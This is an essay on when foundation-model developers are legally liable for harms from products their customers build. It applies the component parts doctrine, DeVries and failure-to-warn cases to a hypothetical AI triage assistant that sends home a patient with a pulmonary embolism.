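# When AI model developers should answer for harms caused by their customers' decisions

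## Who is involved when an AI product causes harm, and what are they responsible for?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and other firms can adapt to many tasks. European Union law calls these "general-purpose AI models". Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Many people use these models through other companies' products, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's triage assistant. When one of those products injures somebody, a court may have to decide which companies should pay, and whether the model's developer is one of them. Very few such cases have reached a judge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can handle them, partly because outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and partly because developers,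 application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

### The supply chain

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that starts with the model developer, which trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds a product on that model. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the product on or with people. The last party is the person affected, who may have had no part in choosing or operating the product. Labels vary between writers, and statutes have their own definitions. Reed and colleagues, for instance, call the integrator the "deployer" and the hospital or bank the "user".

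Several integrators may work on one product, in sequence or side by side. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that builds a tool to check lung X-rays for signs of cancer, buys a voice recognition model from a second company so that doctors can dictate their comments, and supplies the combined product to National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Britain. A patient whose tumour is missed will have dealt only with the hospital.

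The chain from model developer to user can also be very short. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (The News International, 2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. OpenAI trained the model, built the product and offered it to the public, so there was no integrator or hospital between the company and Winters.

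Often, though, the injured person never used the product. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which third parties, groups or society at large frequently bore the harm. Third parties usually have no contract with any company in the chain, so they have to rely on duties that the law imposes, whatever the companies have agreed among themselves about who bears a loss.

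### How firms adapt a model

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model by how invasive they are. The least invasive leave the model itself unchanged. An integrator can write instructions, known as a prompt, that accompany each request, or change settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

The next level connects the model to documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection, such as a hospital's protocols, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model stays unchanged. Researchers have tried this in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, because models working from prompts alone tend to invent facts and perform inconsistently. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier tests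 in which agreement between models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In fine-tuning, the integrator trains the model further on new examples or on feedback about its answers, which alters the numerical parameters that produce its output. Finally, in distillation, a firm trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

Hacker and Holweg conclude that the developer and whoever customised the model jointly produce every output, and that the customiser's relative influence grows with the depth of the change. This is a sensible description of influence but a less reliable guide to danger, since a single sentence in a prompt can determine which patients a triage tool refers to a doctor.

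### Who knows what

Developers, integrators and deployers each know different things about an AI product. Reed and colleagues note that developers know the limitations and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand their own work best. A hospital knows its patients, its staff and the consequences of a wrong answer, but it may never hear of a weakness that the developer has already found.

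Commercial secrecy accounts for some of this. In other cases nobody upstream has noticed the problem, or it arises only when different companies' components interact, so that no single firm created it and it appears only in use. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that AI supply chains lack the modularity that lets people isolate a failure and correct it. An engineer cannot remove the part of a language model that deals with chest pain and test it separately, as a mechanic could with a brake. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

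### What "responsible" can mean

Lawyers use "responsible" in several senses, the most familiar of which is negligence, or liability for carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement drafted by leading technology barristers, gives a recent account of it. As the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The taskforce thinks a developer of a narrow medical application may well owe patients a duty, but that a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe one where the harm came from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use.

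Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for an injury caused by a defect in its product, however careful the manufacturer was. A defect is a flaw in the manufacture, design or warnings that makes the product less safe than the law requires. Countries differ on whether software counts as a product. In England, strict liability covers AI inside a physical object such as a robot, but probably not AI supplied purely as software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review that limit.

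Both routes require causation. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. American courts also require proximate cause, meaning that the harm must have been a foreseeable result of the negligence. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this test is hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new input. Some scholars answer that only the general kind of failure should have to be foreseeable, because a developer can foresee that its model will sometimes give wrong medical advice, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. The outcome of a case can depend heavily on whether the court requires the particular error to be foreseeable or only the general kind of failure.

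If several companies are liable, the amount each one pays depends on whether liability is joint and several or proportionate. Suppose an injury costs a patient £1 million, a court attributes 20% of the fault to the model developer, 50% to the integrator and 30% to the hospital, and the integrator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full £1 million from either the hospital or the developer. That company may then seek contributions from the others, but risks getting nothing from the integrator. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share, so the patient recovers £500,000 from the developer and the hospital and bears the rest of the loss.

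An organisation can also owe compensation for someone else's mistake. The UK statement gives the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from another firm. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming the developer. If the tool is faulty, the trust may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and then claim a contribution from the developer.

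Regulatory duties are separate from private liability. A company owes them to the state, and a public authority enforces them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market. A provider that fails to report has broken the law, but an injured patient cannot necessarily recover money from it. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Act regulates extensively without addressing private liability. A company can also meet its regulatory duties and still owe damages.

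### One patient, five variants

In a hypothetical case, a model developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A software firm, the integrator, uses it to build a triage assistant. A hospital, the deployer, installs the assistant in its emergency department, where a nurse enters each patient's symptoms and receives an urgency score. A man arrives short of breath, with a swollen and painful calf, which can be signs of a clot moving to the lungs. The assistant gives him a low score, the nurse sends him home, and he has a pulmonary embolism that night.

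Such arrangements already exist. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes nine emergency departments in Shanghai that all used one AI system to recommend urgency levels to triage nurses. Hospitals have reason to want these tools. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) used a model to project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. In the studies covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, but no study attributed a serious adverse event to AI triage.

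The same bad outcome can come about in several ways.

**Variant A: the model misses the sign everywhere.** The foundation model overlooks the link between the calf and the breathlessness in every product built on it, whatever the instructions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives a sense of how often unmodified models err. Among 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the problem as less urgent than it was in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The study tested general chatbots, so it does not show that the same errors would occur in a carefully built product.

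In Variant B, the model can recognise the danger, but the software firm, hoping to please overcrowded hospitals, has written a prompt telling the assistant to keep emergency referrals down. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an instruction can matter. In its model of triage, if missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the assistant should refer whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 17% when *r* = 5 and about 83% when *r* = 0.2. When the researchers stated different values of *r* in the prompt, capable models shifted their advice accordingly, although some small models hardly changed theirs.

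The results from Yamin and colleagues also show how easily variants A and B could be confused. When they asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind OpenAI's consumer health service, ChatGPT Health, for probabilities, it ranked the cases by urgency very well. But the service had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test, which could look like a lack of medical knowledge. Telling GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the service itself, whose instructions OpenAI has not published.

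**In Variant C, the hospital follows the score.** The software firm has warned that the score is only an aid to judgment, but nurses are short of time and managers expect them to keep the queue moving, so they follow it in nearly every case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The system was simulated and wrong suggestions were frequent, so the exact figures would not carry over to a hospital ward.

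**In Variant D, retraining removes the model's caution.** The model would have told the man to stay when the developer supplied it, but it no longer does after the software firm trains it further on medical records to make it sound more like a clinician. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared a small open model with a medically fine-tuned version of it. When a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, the fine-tuned version reversed half of its initially correct judgments, compared with about 27% for the original. The size of the effect varies between fine-tunes. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one medical fine-tune raised a model's rate of unsafe responses from 1.6% to 61.2%, while another raised it only to 4.8%. How the integrator retrains the model therefore matters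 a great deal, and so does the legal threshold of substantial modification, beyond which the law treats whoever altered a product as its new maker.

**Variant E: a fraudster forges letters.** This variant involves no patient. The assistant can also draft medical letters, and a fraudster with access to it produces convincing reports of injuries that never happened. An insurer pays out on them. The assistant has worked as designed, and the harm comes from deliberate fraud by someone outside all three companies.

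### Why neither extreme is obvious

The question is when a company that supplies a general-purpose model should answer for harm that resulted from other people's decisions about how to build on or use it.

If the developer always had to pay in the end, it would be paying for the software firm's prompt and the hospital's staffing, which it may never have seen. The hospital would also have less reason to check whether its nurses still exercise judgment. The rule does have some appeal, because the developer is often the richest company in the chain and the easiest to identify, and the injured person would not have to establish who did what. Hacker and Holweg hold that a developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise solely from a customer's context, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or to warn of known limitations.

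Never holding developers responsible for harms caused by their customers' decisions creates a different problem. Some weaknesses sit in the model and recur in every product built on it, and Brown observes that small downstream firms may lack the access or capability to deal with them. If hospitals used these products, each would settle its own claims, while the developer, which is best able to repair the fault, would pay for none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting any one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention.

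In principle, contracts could pass the cost back from the hospital to the software firm to the model developer. But A&O Shearman warns that, in practice, application developers can end up in a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers and unable to recover their losses from the model's supplier. Sharing the loss isn't simple either. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which one company provides data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and finds that each company's causal share is difficult to prove.

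Several writers therefore propose criteria instead of a fixed answer. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Teichmann (2026), writing about compliance duties under the AI Act, uses control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria can point to different companies in the same case. A developer may have the most technical capability and earn money from every hospital that uses its model, but have had no control over the line of instructions that led to the man being sent home.

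## When is the supplier of a component liable for the finished product?

In American law, the component parts doctrine governs the liability of a company that supplies a part for a product that another firm designs and sells. The standard wording is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 1997. A Restatement has legal force only where courts accept it. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court found that every court to consider the doctrine had accepted it, and cited about thirty decisions.

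Section 5 makes a supplier liable in two situations. In the simpler one, the component is "defective in itself" and the defect causes the harm. For example, if a brake hose splits because its maker used bad rubber, that maker is liable to the injured driver even though another company built the car.

In the other situation, the part itself may be sound. The supplier is liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Outside these two situations, the supplier is not liable for the finished product, and the injured person has to seek compensation from the company that designed it.

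### Why courts usually spare the supplier

In *Kellar v. Inductotherm*, a 1978 federal case, a worker fell into an open pit that a foundry had left around its furnace. The foundry had planned the installation itself, and the furnace's manufacturer knew about the plan. The jury found for the worker, but the judge overturned the verdict because the furnace worked properly and the foundry alone had created the pit. Knowing about the customer's plan did not make the manufacturer responsible for it.

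*Davis* arose from an accident at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the metal presses on the production line and fitted each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when interrupted. Another firm, Orii, drew the layout to specifications from Sharp, the factory's owner. The layout put a robotic unloader in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old worker, reached through the disabled curtain to clear scrap, and a colleague at the control panel restarted the line. Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb. His own expert criticised the line as a whole and said he was not criticising the press as a stand-alone machine. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The Tennessee Supreme Court, answering a question of law from the federal appeals court, adopted section 5 for the state but did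 not rule on the facts.

The official comments to section 5 call it "unjust and inefficient" to make a supplier pay merely because someone else used a sound part badly. The supplier did not choose the design, and to protect itself it would have to learn enough about every customer's business to review decisions the customer is already responsible for. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993), a federal appeals court predicted that such liability would require suppliers to hire machine design experts to examine systems they had no role in developing.

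*The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article that supports section 5, adds that such reviews would price many parts out of the market. It concedes that an injured person may recover little if the assembler goes bankrupt, but argues that this can happen in most product cases and that a supplier's solvency is no reason to sue it. The position is consistent, though it leaves the loss with the injured person, who had even less control over the design than the supplier did.

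Courts apply the same reasoning to raw materials. In the *Silicone Gel Breast Implants* litigation (1997), a company had supplied silicone to manufacturers, which changed it substantially to make implants. The court ruled for the supplier before trial because the manufacturers were far better placed to judge the implants' risks and warn about them. Some material suppliers still left the implant market. A supplier may avoid liability even when its material is toxic and makes up most of the product. In *Shell Oil v. Harrison* (1982), Shell had sold a chemical in bulk, with warnings, to Kerr-McGee, which diluted it to 70% strength and sold it in glass jugs under its own label. A jug broke in a garage and exposed the buyers to the vapour. A Florida appeals court held that Shell had no duty to warn them about a product that another company had formulated, packaged and labelled.

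The decisions are less uniform than these examples suggest, and Fischer (2002), a law professor who reviewed the case law, remarked that on the surface they often look confused and contradictory. He identified four situations in which courts had held suppliers liable: the supplier had also designed the finished product, the part had only one use, the part was dangerous in most of its uses, or the supplier had built the part to a customer's specific design while knowing that the design was unreasonably dangerous. *The Buck Stops Here* notes that a supplier that knows much more than the assembler about the danger of a particular use may also be unable to rely on section 5.

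### Parts that need a dangerous addition

Some products are harmless when delivered but need something dangerous added before they work. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned pumps, blowers and turbines on Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to function, but the manufacturers delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, breathed the fibres and developed cancer. The asbestos companies had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit, so the families sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn.

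Lower courts had split three ways. Some held a manufacturer liable whenever it could foresee that a customer would combine its product with a dangerous one. Others accepted the "bare-metal defense", under which a manufacturer is never liable for parts it did not make, sell or install. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, adopted a third approach between these two. A manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think that users will realise the danger. A product also counts as requiring the part if the manufacturer directs customers to add it, or if the product would be useless without it. The Court limited this test to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors, and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply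 it.

The majority rejected foreseeability as the test because customers can foreseeably combine a product with countless others. Manufacturers would have to imagine and warn about all of them, which would overwhelm users with warnings. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the majority's own test had much the same fault. He would have kept the older rule that a manufacturer must warn only about its own product. Someone who buys a butcher's knife, he wrote, expects a warning about knives, not about undercooked meat. He also asked how to tell whether an addition is "required" or merely the best option available.

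Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, applies *DeVries* to foundation models. She reads the case as making a manufacturer answerable for a later party's additions if it had reason to know of them. She suggests that the developer of an image generator may have to warn or build in safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the generator on child sexual abuse material. But her example would fail the Court's test, because an image generator works without illegal images, whereas the turbine in *DeVries* could not work without asbestos. A closer parallel would be a model that gives usable medical scores only after the integrator switches off a safety filter. Section 10 of the same Restatement, which she also cites, supports her example better. It requires a seller to warn after the sale if it learns, or should learn, that its product poses a substantial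 risk.

The Court also reasoned that the equipment manufacturers knew the finished combination better than the companies that made the asbestos parts. In an AI supply chain, the integrator usually has that knowledge. For the hospital's triage assistant, this part of *DeVries* supports holding the software firm responsible.

### What kind of component is a foundation model?

Section 5 applies to products, and American law has not settled whether a model is one. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld explains that the Restatement's drafters wrote no rule on software because they had too few cases. Geistfeld now leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The project was still drafting its first sections in May 2026 and may take a decade to finish, although courts could cite its drafts sooner. Geistfeld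 thinks physical form mattered in the older cases because a manufacturer's safety decisions were "baked into" an object that a court could judge separately from the manufacturer's conduct, and software can meet that condition too.

Ramakrishnan, his colleague on the project, is more doubtful about treating models as products. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he prefers ordinary negligence as the main basis for claims against model developers. He accepts that some recent decisions treat software as a product, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. But product liability covers only harm that comes through the sale or distribution of a product. It would not cover, for instance, a developer whose careless security let an insider steal an unreleased model. He adds that this limit may also matter when developers release models as open source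 or provide access to them privately.

The reasons behind section 5 would still be relevant if a court treated a model as a service. The buyers in *Shell Oil* sued in negligence as well as strict liability, and *DeVries* was a negligence case. Both courts had to decide how far a supplier's duty extends to another company's product.

If section 5 applies, a court need not decide whether a model is a raw material or a part, because the rule covers both, but the comparison still affects which precedents are closest. A foundation model resembles a raw material in its range of uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that many of those uses are hard or impossible to foresee, and that the law does not blame telephone makers for crimes that people organise by phone. However, the implant manufacturers transformed the silicone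 they bought, while a model accessed online runs on the developer's computers and produces each urgency score itself. In this respect it is closer to a multi-use machine such as Komatsu's press.

Even the comparison with Komatsu is imperfect, because Komatsu sold its presses and had no continuing control over them. A developer that hosts its model can log how customers use it and change it while they are using it. Wang and colleagues cite this continuing access and control as one reason not to exempt upstream companies from responsibility.

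A developer can also sell a purpose-built part, such as a model trained specifically for emergency triage. It then knows what customers will do with the model and can hardly argue that it cannot police many unrelated uses. The model would be close to Fischer's category of parts with a single use. The same company could therefore have a strong defence for its general model and a weak one for its medical version.

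### When is a general-purpose model "defective in itself"?

The judge in *Kellar* could ask whether the furnace itself worked properly, and a court can ask the same about a seat. In *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), a garbage truck driver hurt in a rollover sued the truck's manufacturer, which tried to pass the cost to the company that made the driver's seat. The driver's expert had testified repeatedly that the seat was not defective, and the truck manufacturer had chosen it. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the manufacturer's claim against the seat maker.

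A foundation model has no single job for an expert to test. Wang and colleagues explain that developers train such models on broad objectives, such as predicting the next word, and that evaluators measure general capabilities, such as reasoning. Scores on those tests are often poor predictors of how a model will perform on a particular real task. Prompting and fine-tuning can also make the same model behave very differently on tasks that look alike, so a result that holds under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

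Most testing nevertheless covers only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how auditors examine AI systems, cites a finding that more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% the full system. A developer could offer tests of the model as relevant evidence that its component was sound, but they would not settle whether the triage assistant was safe.

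Courts can get some guidance from the general tests for defects. According to Sharkey, most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, while the Restatement also requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. To apply either test to a model, a court must choose which uses to count when weighing risks and benefits. The fairest choice would be the uses that the developer promoted or plainly knew to be common. Geistfeld's account of what makes something a product suggests where the component ends. The choice of training data and the model's built-in refusals are safety decisions that affect every customer, so they belong to the component, while an instruction that one integrator adds does not.

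The breadth of a fault is also evidence that the component itself is defective. An older Restatement gives the example of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, whose supplier would be liable even though another company roasts and sells them. The beans are dangerous however anyone prepares them. A model that makes the same serious error under every reasonable set of instructions is closer to this example than one that fails only under a strange prompt. Breadth alone doesn't prove a defect, because every available model makes some mistakes under any instructions, and a model with a persistent error that can't feasibly be fixed might still pass a test that weighs risks against benefits.

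Poor warnings alone can make a component defective. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, quotes a passage in which the state's Supreme Court confirmed this. So a developer that knew of a dangerous weakness and left it out of its documentation could be liable for the component even if the design was reasonable.

### How much help is substantial participation?

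Under comment e to section 5, a supplier participates substantially if, for example, at the assembler's invitation, it designs a part to perform specifically within the finished product or helps alter the product to fit the part. It may also do so by playing a large role in choosing the part that best suits the product. Neither making a part to the buyer's specifications nor providing technical service or advice about it is enough by itself. The boundary between advice and design can be narrow. In *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, a Texas Court of Appeals case over an injury at work, the one primary issue was whether the maker of a non-defective component had substantially participated in a defective system.

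Standard documentation for a model is advice about the component, so publishing it should not amount to participation. A ready-made recipe for a triage assistant, with recommended instructions and score thresholds, is harder to classify because comment e protects advice about "a component part" and much of the recipe concerns the finished product. When it adopted section 5, the Tennessee court reasoned that a use is not abnormal if the manufacturer recommended it.

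Hosting gives a developer control over the model and information about its use, but not necessarily any say in the product's design. A company that only runs the model and returns its answers probably does not participate in the sense of section 5. Updates complicate this, because if the developer replaces the model behind a hospital's assistant, the urgency scores can change without any new design decision by the software firm. A court might treat the update as a new component and ask whether it was defective in itself.

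A developer that tailors a model's training to a customer's product could be liable for harm the product causes, depending on who makes the design decisions. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a fabricator built a metal tank to order and cut holes in it for safety devices. The tank was then used in a larger system without the devices. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the fabricator did not have to install them or warn the system's users. A developer is in a similar position if it runs a training job with examples and a target that the software firm chose. But if the developer's own staff select the patient records, decide which answers to reward and test the result for use in triage, they are designing a part to perform specifically within the product.

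Where the developer's engineers work matters less than what they do. A Komatsu technician installed the presses at Sharp's factory, but Orii had drawn the layout. An engineer who spends a month on site fixing the assistant's connection to the hospital's computers has provided a technical service. One who drafts the instructions on which patients to refer has helped to design the assistant, even if the work took an afternoon and was done from another city. Developers who want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to keep their staff out of customers' design decisions, including ones the staff could have made safer.

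### Botero Arcila's five factors

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po, draws on the component and raw-material cases. She divides the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, which may involve different companies, and proposes factors for deciding which of those companies should be liable.

One factor is the relative expertise of the companies, which also decided the silicone case. Another is the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient. A gap in medical knowledge that affects every product is probably cheapest to fix once, during training, while a dangerous instruction is cheapest for whoever wrote it to fix. Botero Arcila would also consider the context of deployment, since a tool used in an emergency department calls for more care than one that drafts newsletters. The remaining factors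 are whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks, and how much each company participated in the harmful outcome.

These considerations overlap with section 5 but could produce different results. Under section 5, a supplier that neither sold a defective component nor substantially participated in the finished product's design is not liable, however foreseeable the danger. *Kellar* is an example, and *DeVries* rejected foreseeability as a sufficient ground for liability. If foreseeability is one factor among several, it could decide the case against a developer that knew hospitals were building triage tools on its model and did nothing. But as Gorsuch pointed out in *DeVries*, when liability depends on many considerations, companies find it harder to know their duties in advance, and courts find it harder to treat like cases alike.

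In a companion report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposes that, as a starting rule, companies along the chain share responsibility if the claimant can show fault. Courts would ease the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence, and some cases would warrant stricter liability. This proposal fits the five factors better than section 5 does, because the factors are matters of degree and so are suited to dividing a loss between companies.

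### Can a court still tell the part from the product?

Wang and colleagues object that the component parts doctrine depends on the part remaining separable from the product. An expert can remove a seat from a truck and examine it. But once an integrator has fine-tuned a model, adapted it to a new setting or built it into a larger application, they argue, nobody can cleanly separate the original components or say which company is responsible for which behaviour. Courts would have to establish in detail what changed and how each change relates to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive.

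Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, describes fine-tuning as "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of a model's behaviour and its risks instead of merely drawing on abilities the model already has. On that view, a fine-tuned model is a different thing from the model the developer supplied. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that injured people usually know far less than the companies about how a model works, and so may struggle to prove that any developer, upstream or downstream, failed to take reasonable care.

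The objection is weaker where the integrator only writes instructions or connects documents, because this leaves the developer's model unchanged. An expert can run the model without the instructions, or with better ones, and compare the answers.

For fine-tuned models, the best reply comes from the raw-material cases. Silicone cannot be recovered from an implant in its original state, and nobody can separate poisoned beans from the coffee in a cup. Section 5 requires a judgment about the component as the supplier sold it and the supplier's role in what followed, which does not depend on taking the product apart. Software makes part of this inquiry easier, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it supplied. An expert can then give the original and retrained versions the same patient's details many times and see whether the original also makes the error. The claimant would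 need access to both versions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead treats an AI system built on another company's model as a stack of layers and assigns liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. Being recorded as the system's owner would not by itself make the downstream company responsible for layers it cannot control. This approach works well when the fault lies in one layer, but it does not help when a cautious model and a sensible set of hospital protocols produce a bad score only in combination.

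Under Section 5, if the parts are sound but their combination is dangerous, the defect by default lies in the integration. The company that designed the product is then liable, along with any supplier that substantially participated in the design. Wang and colleagues are right that finding out whether the defect lies in the parts or the integration could be slow and costly. The cost may also fall on a small integrator that cannot inspect the model it bought, even when the problem began upstream. Their objection is therefore stronger against the expense of applying the doctrine to fine-tuned models than against its logic.

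### The rule applied to the triage assistant

The man's case against the developer is strongest in Variant A, where the model misses the warning sign in every product, because he can argue that the model itself is defective. He would still have to show that the error went beyond the mistakes such models ordinarily make, for instance by showing that a feasible change in training would have removed it. The gap between the best and worst chatbots on high-risk respiratory cases would help him argue that a safer design was possible, although the sample was small. He would also have to show that the defect caused his injury, meaning that a sound model would have given him a high score and the nurse would then have kept him in.

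The developer's marketing could decide the case. In *Parker v. Warren* (1973), a spectator was hurt when bleachers collapsed, and a Tennessee court refused to hold the lumber supplier strictly liable because the supplier had not known what the buyer was building and had not recommended the inferior grade of wood. A developer whose terms exclude medical use would compare itself to that supplier, but one that advertises its hospital customers could not do so convincingly. If the man proves the defect, he may also have a claim against the software firm, which sold the finished assistant. The firm could then try to recover from the developer, as the truck manufacturer tried to do in *Bostrom*, but unlike that manufacturer, it could show that the part was defective.

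In Variant B, the model is sound and the danger comes from the software firm's instruction to keep referrals down, so section 5 protects the developer as it does the furnace manufacturer. The man could argue that a well-designed model would refuse such an instruction, but the judge in *Kellar* rejected a similar argument, holding that a furnace is not defective merely because it fails to protect people from somebody else's design. Seeing the instruction on its servers would not normally make the developer liable either, since the furnace manufacturer also knew its customer's plan. The exception for superior knowledge might apply if the developer understood the danger and could tell that the software firm did not. But if one of the developer's engineers helped to write the instruction, the developer would have participated in the design, and the quality of its model would be no defence.

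In Variant D, the software firm's retraining has removed the model's original caution. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points out that American product liability looks for a defect at the time of sale, and concludes that when a downstream company strips out a developer's safeguards, the developer's liability should shrink and that of deployers or users should grow. Section 5 similarly protects the developer and makes the software firm responsible, provided that the firm chose the training data and the developer only supplied the model or the computers. If the developer's staff designed the retraining, they took part in designing the product, and the developer loses that protection.

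The developer's position is also weaker if it sold the model for retraining, knew that retraining on ordinary medical records tended to remove the model's caution, and told nobody. The man could then argue that the model lacked a necessary warning and was already defective when the software firm received it.

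## When may a supplier leave it to a business customer to warn the public?

A component with a hidden danger needs a warning, but its supplier rarely meets the people the finished product can hurt, so American courts have to decide when warning the customer is enough. They usually start from section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Under that section, a supplier is liable to the people it should expect to use a product if it knows or has reason to know that the product is likely to be dangerous in that use, has no reason to believe they will realise the danger, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them.

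Comment n to the section covers goods that reach users through someone else. It treats telling the buyer everything about a danger as only a way of informing the users, which is enough only if it gives "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach them. A supplier may normally trust an ordinary buyer to pass on a warning about a minor hazard, but it may have to do more if it knows that the buyer is careless, or if the buyer would lose money by telling the truth. The supplier must also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the burden of further precautions. If the article is very dangerous, relying even on a careful buyer may be unreasonable.

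Many courts apply comment n using six factors from *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros.* (1984), a silica case: how dangerous the product is, what it is for, what form the warnings took, how reliable the buyer is, how large the risk is, and how hard it would be to warn every user directly. The *Restatement (Third)* considers only the gravity of the risk, the likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on, and whether a direct warning would be feasible and effective. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's highest court has adopted this shorter list, in a case about a boat passenger.

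### *Webb v. Special Electric*

William Webb worked as a warehouseman and truck driver for a pipe distributor. Between 1969 and 1979 he handled Transite, an asbestos cement pipe that gave off dust and carried no warning label. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products, had made the pipe. Special Electric had brokered Johns-Manville's purchases of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, which went straight from a South African mining company to Johns-Manville's factories. The pipe's recipe did not include crocidolite, but traces got in because the factory recycled broken scraps of other products.

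A jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn and assigned it 18% of the fault, Johns-Manville 49% and others 33%. The trial judge overturned the verdict after Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer. An appeal court disagreed with the judge, as did all seven justices of the California Supreme Court in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), which formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine for the state.

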